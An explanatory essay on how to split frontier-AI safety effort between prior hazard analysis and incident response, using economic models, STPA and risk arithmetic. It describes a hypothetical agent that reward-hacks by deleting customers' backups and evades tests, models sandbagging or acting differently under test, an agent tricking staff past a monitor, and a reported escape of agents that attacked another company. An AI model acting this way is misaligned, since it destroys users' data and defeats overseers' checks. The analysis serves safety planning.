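# Prior hazard analysis or incident response capacity: where safety effort on frontier AI should go

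## What are prior hazard analysis and incident response, and why weigh one against the other?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. People working to make these systems safe can try to prevent failures or prepare to deal with them. Ex-ante hazard analysis, or prior analysis for short, is the systematic search for hazards, and for ways to remove them, before anyone trains, tests or releases a system. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, such as an access key that opens more than it should. Response capacity is the people, tools, authority and practice that a developer or government needs to detect, stop and repair a failure once it has begun.

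Prior analysis mostly produces documents. A threat model lists the dangers, actors and routes to harm that safeguard designers had in mind. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Response capacity is harder to see on paper. It includes an engineer on call at night, a working switch and someone allowed to use it. For governments, it also includes emergency powers, the legal authority to order unusual measures at once, such as suspending an AI model.

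### One failure, from cause to recovery

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages other firms' cloud storage. In training, the developer rewards the agent for lowering storage bills. Deleting old backups lowers bills, so the agent learns to delete any backup that looks unused. The developer's testers check for lost data, but every backup in their test environment is labelled as protected, and the agent leaves labelled files alone. Many customers never label anything. The developer releases the agent on a Monday, and at 2:00 on Tuesday morning it starts deleting customers' backups at a rate of one customer a minute.

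At 6:10 a customer complains, and the support desk files the complaint as user error. By 8:30 an engineer has noticed a pattern, but she doesn't have the authority to shut off a product that earns money. At 9:40 she finds a manager who has it, and he revokes the agent's access. The response delay, the time from the first harmful act to containment, is 7 hours and 40 minutes, and in that time the agent has reached 460 customers. The engineers then carry out a rollback, replacing the deployed version with an earlier one. Nine in ten of the affected customers have a second copy of their data elsewhere and recover, but the other 46 lose theirs permanently.

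Prior analysis offered at least three chances to prevent this, any of which would have spared all 460 customers. Someone could have asked, when setting the reward, what the easiest way to lower a storage bill is. Someone could have put unlabelled backups into the test environment. Or the developer could have required a person's approval for any deletion, which needs much less foresight because it takes only a general worry about deletion, not a theory of what the agent has learned.

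Response capacity could still have limited the harm later. If the support desk had taken the 6:10 complaint seriously and been able to act on it at once, the agent would have reached 250 customers, and about 25 would have lost their data permanently. An automatic alarm on unusual deletions, together with an on-call engineer allowed to act alone, might have stopped the agent in ten minutes, with ten customers hit and perhaps one permanent loss. The alarm works even if nobody understands what went wrong with the reward, but it can't prevent all the harm. The irreversible share is the part of expected harm that no response can undo or limit once it has begun. It is small in this story only because the harm arrives one customer at a time. If the agent had deleted everything within a second, all 46 permanent losses would have been part of that share.

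This was an incident, meaning an event in which a system caused harm or broke its limits. If an engineer had caught the agent about to delete a real customer's files during a trial the week before, that would have been a near miss, an event that almost became an incident. If the model had been open-weight, meaning that the developer had published its trained parameters so that anyone could copy and run it, the manager's order at 9:40 would have stopped only the copies on the developer's own machines.

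### What is scarce

A developer has to weigh the two against each other because both need money, specialist staff and time before release, all of which are limited. For a rich developer, money may not be the tightest limit. Specialist staff are harder to add, because the people who know a model well enough to write a revealing test are largely the same people needed to respond to an incident, and more money can't produce more of them within a month. Time before release is short, and a competitor may release first during any week spent on testing. Incident drills take up the same weeks, because a team can't practise shutting down a system that does not exist yet.

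Governments have limited regulatory attention and political will. An official who spends a month reading safety cases can't use that time for a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through their decisions in a simulated emergency. A legislature that has passed one difficult AI law may not take up another for years, so any testing duties or emergency powers left out of the first may have to wait.

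Scarce resources also weaken response, because a complaint at 6:10 helps only if a competent person has time to read it. *On the Edge*, a study of nuclear power plants, traces neglected warnings partly to limited resources and to how organisations allocate them.

### Wildavsky's anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent years on the same choice in other fields. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* dated a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he attacked the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that without errors nobody learns, and the faults of early models stay uncorrected. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies, in definitions quoted by Forbes ASAP's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (1997). Anticipation is "a mode of control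 by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and his example is forbidding the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have shown themselves, and to bounce back, as a biomedical industry does in his example when it can create new drugs for new diseases.

Prior hazard analysis is roughly what Wildavsky meant by anticipation. Incident response capacity is only part of what he meant by resilience, which also included wealth, a variety of competing technologies, and many small experiments by many people. So an argument for resilience in his sense is not automatically an argument for incident teams.

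*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a critical review of the book, lays out the case's three premises. The principle of uncertainty is that we can never be certain about outcomes. The axiom of connectedness is that the same acts and objects carry both safety and harm, so removing a danger also removes some protection. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, by Nichols and Wildavsky, gives the example of reactors, where each new safety device interacts with other parts of the plant, sometimes in ways that create a new threat. The rule of sacrifice is that a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks, because a system whose parts never face danger loses the ability to adapt to new dangers.

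Wildavsky's preference depended on how well people can predict a change and how well they know what to do about it. According to Short, he favoured anticipation only where both predictability and knowledge are high. Where only one is high, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, since badly aimed prevention may do more harm than good and uses up resources that would have improved safety elsewhere. This test might sort measures within a single product, such as the storage agent. Developers can predict that an agent with permission to delete may delete the wrong thing, and engineers know the remedy. The particular lesson the storage agent learned from its reward was much harder to predict. By Wildavsky's standard, the developer should restrict the permission but should not try to list every wrong lesson that training might teach.

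In the book, Wildavsky makes an exception for large-scale harm, which he agrees society should sometimes try to prevent. His earlier work gives the reasoning. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But the nightmares that might occur have no limit, and a society can exhaust itself guarding against ones that never come. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and to counter the rest as they occurred, and he granted that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

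The letter touches on the problem of knowing which evils are the most dangerous before they have happened, but doesn't solve it. Wildavsky wrote that anticipation depends on experience or theory, and that only theory is left where experience is unsafe. His exception for catastrophe therefore applies exactly where anticipation has the least basis. Short proposes investing in the basic sciences that produce theory, which he thinks Wildavsky undervalued in favour of practical trial and error.

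Several of Short's other objections also matter for AI. Wildavsky inferred from rising safety that the benefits of new things outweigh their dangers. Short answered that scientists often discover hazards through careful monitoring, and that active governments paid for much of the monitoring that lengthened lives. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that improves safety, an assumption that empirical studies have seldom supported. He thought Wildavsky neglected fairness by counting total benefits and harms while giving little attention to who suffers from other people's errors.

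Perhaps the most serious difficulty concerns the rule of sacrifice. Spare parts and competing firms divide risks only if they fail independently. Wildavsky himself stated this condition, and Short calls it critical because complex and tightly coupled systems often violate it. The 460 customers in the storage example all run the same agent with the same fault, so none of them serves as a backup for the others.

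Writers on AI have taken both sides of this dispute. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) is a think-tank post about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It applies the three premises and concludes that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any AI safety strategy, since parts of a system must face risks. That follows if a failure stays within the part where it began. It is less convincing for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because publication lets many more people study and adapt the model but also makes rollback impossible. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* leans the other way. It treats AI as an example of a threat against which reducing the probability of the event may achieve more than increasing resilience. It does not reject resilience in general, and counts Venice's handling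 of the Black Death as a case in which both approaches seem to have worked.

### Surprises that nobody listed

Wildavsky wrote mainly about whole societies, while resilience engineering, a school of safety research that grew up in the 2000s, studies how organisations such as power plants and hospitals cope with conditions outside their plans. Its companion idea, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Motet (2017) describes an older view, in which safety is the absence of unacceptable risk, usually with a numerical threshold such as a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The newer view gives a reason to fund adaptation to unforeseen events, and the risk analyst Woody Epstein makes perhaps the clearest case for this in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. He draws on Herb Hecht's findings that in well-tested software, rarely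 used code fails more often than code in constant use, rare conditions cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and those failures do more damage. Good analysis removes the familiar faults, so any failure that still occurs is more likely to be strange and severe, with no procedure for it, although the total number of failures may have fallen a great deal. Epstein extends the findings to nuclear plants on his own judgement, in what he calls a personal essay, so the extension is plausible but has not been measured. It is also rather unclear what to fund. Carpenter et al. (2012) distinguish resilience to familiar shocks from resilience to unheard-of ones. They list reserves, modularity, monitoring, leadership and trust among the conditions for coping with unheard-of shocks, and describe the ways of building this resilience as an emerging area of research.

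### Where the boundary blurs

The deletion alarm belongs to response capacity, but somebody had to decide beforehand that deletions were worth counting. Every response plan contains similar choices, such as which logs to keep, what counts as abnormal and who may act alone. These choices come from a threat model, even if nobody wrote it down. The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that what organisations anticipate affects both how likely accidents are and how well people respond to them.

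Clarke's book on a 1981 fire in Binghamton, New York, which Short also reviews, describes a failure of both prevention and response. An electrical fault in the mechanical room of a state office building started a fire, and toxic soot spread through the building and into the streets. The soot would have stayed in the mechanical room if the state had not exempted itself from its own fire code, which required builders to seal ventilation shafts near such rooms. The response then failed even though modern science was available. More than twenty organisations negotiated at length over who was responsible and how much contamination was acceptable, and the experts could not define the hazard well enough to guide them. An earlier analysis of what such a fire releases, and of who would take charge, might have shortened the aftermath.

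Analysis can also build response capacity as a by-product. Epstein thinks that making a risk assessment matters several times more than the numbers it produces, because people who have questioned the assumptions and played through odd scenarios react better to an event that was never in the model. A tabletop exercise has a similar effect. In the storage case, an afternoon's exercise would probably have revealed that the engineer on duty had no authority to stop the agent, and the developer could have given her that authority before release.

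Testers also learn from incidents. After the Tuesday deletions, the developer's testers will include unlabelled backups in their tests. They would have learned the same thing from a near miss, with less harm. A developer that cuts its monitoring to pay for more testing loses some of the evidence that would help its testers decide where to look.

Prior analysis prevents harm only from hazards that somebody thought of or that a general precaution happens to cover. Response capacity can also work on failures nobody thought of, if someone notices them while there is still something to save. Almost no developer or government has to choose only one. Lodge (2009) describes the public management of risk as decisions about levels of anticipation and of resilience, and Wildavsky himself wrote in 1979 that the choice is "not so much one or the other but the balance between them."

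The practical question is where to put the next unit of effort, such as a developer's next specialist hire, the next week before a release, or the next hour of a regulator's attention. The answer depends on what is already in place and how much the next addition would achieve. It also depends on the irreversible share and on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A faster takeoff would give people fewer incidents to learn from. Wildavsky believed that the governments of his day had leaned too far towards anticipation. Whether people who work on frontier AI have done the same is a question of fact that his book can't settle.

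## How would effort be divided between them in principle?

Economists have had a simple model of this choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Besides buying insurance, people can lower the chance of a loss, which the paper calls self-protection, or lower its size, which it calls self-insurance. *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of the research that followed, gives the household examples of window bars, which make a burglary less likely, and sprinklers, which limit fire damage but can't stop a fire from starting. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make the rest less severe.

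Prior analysis is mostly self-protection, and response capacity is mostly self-insurance. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, divides cyber risk measures in about the same way, counting firewalls and access controls as self-protection and backups and incident response as self-insurance. Chong also counts the monitoring of individual computers as self-protection, which seems right only if the monitoring catches an intruder before any damage. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, extend the categories beyond private firms to national security. Both kinds of spending must come before the loss, since a response team that a developer hires after an accident is no use for that accident.

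### Why proportions matter

Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of losing $100 million. The expected loss is the chance times the size, or $10 million. One more tester would lower the chance to 9%, which saves $1 million on average. One more response engineer would lower the size of the loss to $80 million, which saves $2 million on average.

If p is the chance of a loss and L is its size, the expected loss is p × L. Lowering p by Δp reduces the expected loss by Δp × L, and lowering L by ΔL reduces it by p × ΔL. As proportions of the expected loss, these reductions are Δp/p and ΔL/L. So if the two hires cost the same, the developer should choose the one who cuts their own factor by the larger proportion. Here that is the engineer, who cuts the size by a fifth, while the tester cuts the chance by a tenth.

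That reasoning suits somebody who cares only about the average. Ehrlich and Becker allowed for people who dislike risk, using a utility function u for the value that a person puts on a given amount of wealth. In a slightly simplified form, someone with wealth w who spends c on self-protection has an expected utility of

p(c) × u(w − c − L) + (1 − p(c)) × u(w − c)

where p(c) falls as c rises. For self-insurance the expression is the same, except that p stays fixed and L falls with spending.

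A more risk-averse person always wants more self-insurance, because it takes money from the good outcome and improves the bad one. Self-protection makes the bad outcome rarer but also slightly worse, since the person bears both its expense and the loss. Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person may therefore want less of it. With a quadratic utility function, for example, greater risk aversion increases self-protection if the chance of loss is below one half and reduces it if the chance is above one half. Bleichrodt (2022), in *The prevention puzzle*, notes that fifty years of work on this simple model have produced few clear predictions that could guide policy.

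The result probably matters less for frontier AI than it seems to. According to Courbage and colleagues, risk aversion tends to raise self-protection too when the chance of loss is close to zero, as people hope it is for a catastrophe. Their survey also includes a finding by Briys and others that a cautious person may want less self-insurance if it might fail, because the worst outcome is then to pay for a remedy that does nothing and still suffer the full loss. The person can't be certain that the remedy works until a loss occurs, and much the same is true of a rollback that nobody has practised.

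The way an organisation measures risk can also lead it to spend on only prevention or only response. A company's 95% value-at-risk is the loss it has a 95% chance of not exceeding. If the company faces a 10% chance of one disaster and no other losses, its value-at-risk is the full cost of the disaster. If it lowers the chance to 5%, its value-at-risk drops to zero, whether the disaster would cost a million dollars or a trillion. Chong proves that such a company does best, by its own measure, to do nothing, to spend on self-protection alone until it reaches the threshold, or to spend on self-insurance alone. Tail value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, does depend on the size of the loss, so a mixture can be best under that measure. A regulator who required only that the chance of a catastrophe stay below some number would give AI developers the same kind of incentive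 as value-at-risk, because they would get no credit for being able to limit the catastrophe.

### Layers that multiply

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply similar reasoning to the end of the human species. In their account a risk has to get through three layers of defence. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts, response keeps a catastrophe from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is

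p = c × g × e

Halving any of these chances halves p, so they advise asking which of c, g and e people can halve most often. Subtracting a fixed amount lowers p more when it comes off a smaller chance. If c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.2, then p is 0.02. Taking 0.1 off c lowers p to 0.01, but taking 0.1 off g lowers it only to 0.016.

A chance close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Their example is a large asteroid. People might deflect it beforehand or store food to survive the aftermath, but they could do almost nothing between the impact and the global damage. The budget should therefore go to the other two layers rather than to response.

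Where every layer has a decent chance of working, diminishing returns are a reason to divide the money among them. The first improvements to a layer tend to be the cheapest, and after a while it costs less to halve another layer's chance of failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should go to all three layers. A small budget may run out before it is worth moving to a second layer, so a small AI company or a new government office could reasonably put everything into one kind of work at first.

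They define response broadly, including measures taken in advance to reduce the damage after it starts. An AI developer's on-call engineers and working switches fit this definition. Resilience in their sense means things like shelters and food stores. AI developers have little to do with those, so a model of how developers divide their effort can leave out resilience and keep the other two layers.

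### An illustration with numbers

The formula below is an illustration, and the numbers in it are assumptions chosen to show how it behaves. None is an estimate for a real AI system. Set the harm to expect with no safety effort at 1. Then

Remaining loss = (1 − f·a) × [(1 − i)(1 − r) + i]

Here f is the foreseeable share of hazards, weighted by the harm they would do, and a is the fraction of those foreseeable hazards that prior analysis removes. The irreversible share of harm is i, and r is the fraction of reversible harm that response averts. The first bracket is the share of harm that gets past analysis. The second is the fraction of that harm that also gets past response, which includes all the irreversible harm and the reversible harm that responders fail to stop. It simplifies to 1 − r(1 − i).

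If f = 0.6, a = 0.5 and r = 0.2, analysis removes half of the foreseeable 60% of harm and leaves 0.7 of the total. If all harm is reversible (i = 0), response averts a fifth of what remains and leaves 0.56. If the developer then has enough resources to raise either a or r by 0.1, raising r reduces harm more. Raising a to 0.6 lowers the first bracket from 0.7 to 0.64, a cut of 8.6%, while raising r to 0.3 lowers the second from 0.8 to 0.7, a cut of 12.5%.

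If half the harm is irreversible, the step in analysis still cuts the loss by 8.6%, because i does not appear in the first bracket. The step in response now lowers the second bracket only from 0.9 to 0.85, which cuts the loss by 5.6%, so analysis is the better use of effort.

The order flips where the two proportional cuts are equal:

f / (1 − f·a) = (1 − i) / (1 − r(1 − i))

Solving for i gives 1 − f / (1 − f(a − r)), which is about 0.27 with these numbers. So a developer who believed these estimates would prefer response if responders could in principle undo or limit at least nearly three quarters of the harm.

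Each layer also has a limit. Even if analysis removed every foreseeable hazard, the 40% that nobody could foresee would still reach the responders. Responders can at best stop the reversible harm from whatever gets past analysis, so the irreversible share remains. A developer with a very large budget reaches both limits and can then reduce harm further only by changing f or i, for example through research that makes more hazards foreseeable.

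### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The comparison assumes that a step of 0.1 takes the same effort in either layer, though there is no particular reason why it should. If all harm is reversible, analysis is the better use of effort when its step takes less than about 69% of the effort of a step in response. If half the harm is irreversible, response is the better use when its step takes less than roughly that same share of the effort of a step in analysis.

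The formula also leaves out that a layer usually gets harder to improve as it gets stronger. With i = 0, raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the loss by an eighth, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it by half. Equal steps are therefore more valuable in a layer that is already strong, and a developer who ignored the growing difficulty would put all its effort into one layer. Suppose instead that a month of work removes a tenth of whatever a layer still misses. Then a month on analysis raises a from 0.5 to 0.55, and a month on response raises r from 0.2 to 0.28, because the weaker layer has more left to fix. This assumption, which few people would think to dispute, moves the flip from 0.27 to about 0.52.

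The foreseeable share, f, is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the hazards that nobody has thought of. In the table, a = 0.5 and r = 0.2 throughout, and only f varies.

| Foreseeable share f | Cut in loss from raising a by 0.1 | Irreversible share above which analysis is the better buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 5.8% | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 8.6% | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 12.0% | 0.03 |
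| 0.9 | 16.4% | none: analysis is always better |

Two people who agree about everything else could still give opposite advice if one puts f at 0.45 and the other at 0.75. Neither could easily prove the other wrong before an incident. Afterwards, investigators can ask whether anyone had listed the hazard, which gives some evidence, although hindsight makes most hazards look foreseeable.

The formula also applies a single f to all hazards, but people may be worst at foreseeing catastrophes, which was the problem with Wildavsky's exception for catastrophes. Suppose half the harm is irreversible, and people can foresee 60% of the reversible half but a smaller share of the irreversible half. Analysis remains the better choice until that smaller share drops to about 22%. Below that, response is better, even though it can't reduce irreversible harm, because analysis would reduce so little of it.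 A high share of irreversible harm therefore favors analysis only if analysts have a fair chance of finding the hazards that cause it.

The formula also leaves out time, although r will fall if the harm grows while responders are still deciding what to do. It treats i as fixed, but designers can sometimes change it. For example, the storage agent's developer could have made every deletion wait 30 days in a holding area. A change that lowered i from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the loss by only 2.2% if r = 0.2, but by 13.3% if r = 0.8, because making harm reversible helps little unless responders are ready to reverse it.

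### When one kind of effort makes the other cheaper or more useful

Two activities are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less worthwhile, and complements if it makes the other more worthwhile. Chong looks first at costs. If prevention and recovery compete for the same budget and staff, more of one raises the cost of adding to the other. If an upgrade gives both of them shared information and a shared setup, having one makes the other cheaper. If separate vendors supply them, their costs may be unrelated. An AI developer probably faces a mix of the first two cases, because the same few specialists write the tests and respond to alarms, while one good set of logs serves both jobs.

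The benefits of analysis and response overlap even when the two share no costs. In the illustration with i = 0, the step in response saves 0.07 units of loss when a = 0.5 but only 0.064 when a = 0.6, because better analysis leaves responders less loss to prevent. In Chong's model, the two become complements only if shared costs outweigh this overlap. The overlap matters more when the decision-maker looks mainly at the worst outcomes. Someone who judges by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and has already brought the chance of loss below 5%, gives the overlap twenty times the weight that someone judging by the ordinary average does. Chong's results therefore do not support the view that a careful organisation should always raise both together.

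Chong's model lets each activity change the other's cost, but not how well the other works. For AI, the second effect may be larger. Responders can learn from analysis what to watch and which controls to use. With i = 0, a step in analysis that also raised r from 0.2 to about 0.234 would cut the loss as much as the direct step in response. Testers also learn from incidents and near misses. With i = 0.5, a step in response that also raised a from 0.5 to about 0.537 would match the direct step in analysis. Spillovers this small are enough to cancel the lead that either kind of effort had in the worked example. A threat model that responders never use is worth less than the formula implies, and so is an incident team that never reports back to the testers.

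Good incident response can also weaken the motive for prevention. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker explain that insurance usually discourages self-protection if insurers can't observe it, because insurance narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. If insurers can observe self-protection and lower the premium in return, people may protect themselves more than they would without insurance. Similarly, a developer with a trusted rollback button might test less, and a regulator could counter this by checking the tests as well as the button.

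Developers may also do too little prevention because other people share the benefit. Courbage and colleagues describe a model by Kunreuther and Muermann in which one party's loss can contaminate others. When the parties cannot coordinate, each spends too little on self-protection. The formula above leaves this effect out because it adds up all the harm regardless of who bears it.

### When one failure defeats both

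Multiplying the two brackets assumes that response works as well on the hazards analysis missed as on any others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much independence can matter. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they fail in exactly the same conditions, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing.

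Dung and Mai examined how seven AI safety techniques might fail under seven general conditions, including a developer's unwillingness to accept the cost of safety and a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. They tentatively concluded, from theory alone, that the techniques share many failure modes but also differ noticeably. All seven work mainly through training and design. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and safety evaluations, which they considered promising additions because they work differently. Their analysis therefore doesn't measure how often prior hazard analysis and incident response fail together, but both of the conditions above could plausibly weaken both. A developer who won't pay for tests may not pay for overnight incident staff either, and a sudden jump in ability could make the tests out of date and the response plan too slow.

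The storage agent from the first section shows how a shared failure can arise from an ordinary mistake. The testers assumed that customers label their backups. If the engineer who built the deletion alarm had worked from the same threat model, she might have set it to count only labelled backups. The agent would have passed the test and then deleted unlabelled backups without setting off the alarm, so the second layer would have added no protection against the testers' mistake.

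A hazard can also damage the response directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn planners against storing their power-cut plan on computers. The storage agent might delete the only copy of the version that the engineers need for a rollback. One incident can disable the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation, two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to it, so controllers could not keep taxiing planes and departing planes on separate routes.

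This matters more as safety improves, as a small change to the illustration shows. Suppose that a tenth of all harm comes from hazards that defeat both layers completely, and let i = 0. At the starting values, the remaining loss rises only from 0.56 to about 0.60. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.8, it rises from 0.09 to 0.18, and the shared hazards cause more than half of it. More effort of the same kind in either layer can't reduce the harm from those hazards.

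Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often if it fails in different conditions from the other techniques. The storage developer might therefore buy an alarm from engineers who have never seen the testers' threat model, even if it is slightly worse.

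## What can more prior analysis find, and what does it miss?

In the last section's formula, the contribution of prior analysis is the hazards that people can foresee, f, times the fraction of those that they remove, a. How much people foresee depends partly on how they look, and how much they remove depends on whether anyone acts on the findings.

### Threat models and capability thresholds

Threat modelling usually starts from a feared outcome, such as an attack on a power grid. Analysts then work backwards, asking who would attempt it, by what route, and which step is too hard for that person today. If an AI model might make that step easy, they write a test for it. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) gives the example of testing the claim that a model can't help a technical user who is not a security expert to find and exploit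 weaknesses in a realistic setting.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It also requires safeguards during development for a model with a Critical capability, which could open new routes to severe harm.

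To get onto this list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability is sensible, because nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure, but it leaves the least understood dangers without thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI was still working out threat models for long-range autonomy, for models that undermine safeguards, and for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Fifteen months later a group of its agents got out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had identified much of that danger in advance, but had not yet set a point at which it would have to stop.

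A good test result shows only that these testers, with the tools and time they had, did not get the model to do the dangerous thing. Somebody else may manage it later. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track how often this happens and to set levels at which further progress is blocked.

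Testing can miss rare failures even when the model behaves normally. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean trials under conditions like those of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that for computer-controlled safety systems engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large trained model.

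### Adding up the ways to fail

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to try to estimate the total risk. They draw each sequence of events that could lead to harm, estimate a probability for every step, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in training has a 2% chance of finding a gap in the network, and that the monitor would miss this 10% of the time. The chance of both happening is 0.2%. The agent also has a 0.5% chance of tricking an employee into giving it access, which the monitor would miss 40% of the time. This adds another 0.2%, for a total of 0.4%. Halving the chance of a network gap would reduce the total by 0.1 percentage points. Improving the monitor so that it misses trickery only 10% of the time would reduce it by 0.15, so that is the better fix if the two cost the same. The ranking could stay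 the same even if the numbers were fairly inaccurate, which is one reason to do the exercise even when nobody trusts the total.

But the total leaves out any sequence that nobody drew, and the calculation doesn't show that it is missing. The inputs are also weaker for AI than for older technologies. A reactor analyst can look up how often a type of pump has failed, but a newly trained model has no such record, and its predecessor's record may no longer apply.

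### An STPA example: restarting a paused run

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every component works as intended. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe and why a sensible person might take it anyway.

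Suppose a developer has paused a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because an agent reached the internet. OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. It held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

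In the example, the loss is damage to other people's computers. The hazard is that agents can reach the internet while nobody is watching them. The controller is a research director, and the control action is the order to resume. The director gets information from a red team, which attacks the developer's own defences, and from the engineers who run the monitor. An analyst using STPA checks four ways the order could be unsafe.

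| How the order could be unsafe | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The director doesn't give it when it is needed | Work on a better monitor stays paused too, while staff go on using older agents under the weak one |
| The director gives it in the wrong conditions | The network still has a gap |
| The director gives it too early or in the wrong order | Engineers have closed the gap but have not yet connected the monitor |
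| The order stays in force too long | The model becomes much more capable, and nobody reviews the approval |

The hazard in the first row is easy to overlook because a pause looks safe by definition. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved paused workloads to more secure environments, which reduces this hazard.

In the second row, a careful director might restart a run with a gap in the network because the red team reported that it had found no way out. But the red team had used last month's model, and the new one is better at finding gaps. A search for broken parts would find none, because the report was accurate, the director read it correctly, and the engineers fixed every fault on their list. The remedy is a rule that the red team's report must name the model it used, and that the approval lapses once the model in training is clearly more capable. The run should then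 pause by default, so that safety doesn't depend on a busy person remembering to send an order.

The example took a few paragraphs and no data. But the director could have followed every rule and still missed a danger outside the diagram, such as the run's effect on a supplier nobody had drawn. STPA doesn't give probabilities either, so the developer needs another way to decide which of the four rows to work on first.

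### How complete are the lists?

Investigators could measure the completeness of hazard analyses by going back to accidents at sites that had one on file. They would list the causes of each accident and count how many the earlier analysis had included. If it had included 70 of 100 causes, it would be 70% complete by this measure.

The figure can make the analysis look worse than it was, because it leaves out hazards that analysts found and engineers removed before they caused an accident. It can also make the analysis look better than it was, because almost any accident can count as a match for a vague entry such as "operator error." A similar study of frontier AI would have few cases, since serious accidents are recent and developers publish only part of their analyses.

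Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Changing the method of analysis can therefore uncover more hazards, but two systems are too few to show how often it will. The result also can't show how many hazards STPA itself missed. Both systems have a specific function, which makes them easier to analyse than a general-purpose model.

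Bloomfield and Rushby are much more pessimistic about hazards to society. They claim that every new systemic hazard from recent computer systems went unrecognised until the harm was done, citing the tracking of people's online activity to sell advertising and the effects of social media algorithms. "Every" is probably too strong, because they don't report a search for earlier warnings, which can exist for years without reaching anybody who has to respond to them.

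Collman, Rogero and Brewer explain in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the petroleum industry often classes a risk as unknown if the institution did not expect it, even if some employee did. The risk becomes known only when somebody has documented it and management has either signed off on it or made a plan to reduce it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees wrote to executives about security months before the company's agents escaped, and the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the report is right, the hazard was part of f in the formula and the failure was in a, so another analyst would have added little.

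### Whether the returns diminish

A developer can estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed before any accident happens. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and two teams of analysts can do much the same. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another, working separately, lists 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is 60. The teams have listed 50 between them, so about 10 are still missing.

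A third team as good as the second would then find about five new hazards, and a fourth would find two or three, so on these assumptions returns diminish quickly. But the estimate holds only if the teams search in different ways. If both had started from the same threat model, they might have had 28 hazards in common, and the same calculation would suggest that only one was missing. The developer would then stop looking when it had the most reason to bring in somebody with a different method. A count also doesn't measure severity, and the hazard that every team misses may be the most harmful.

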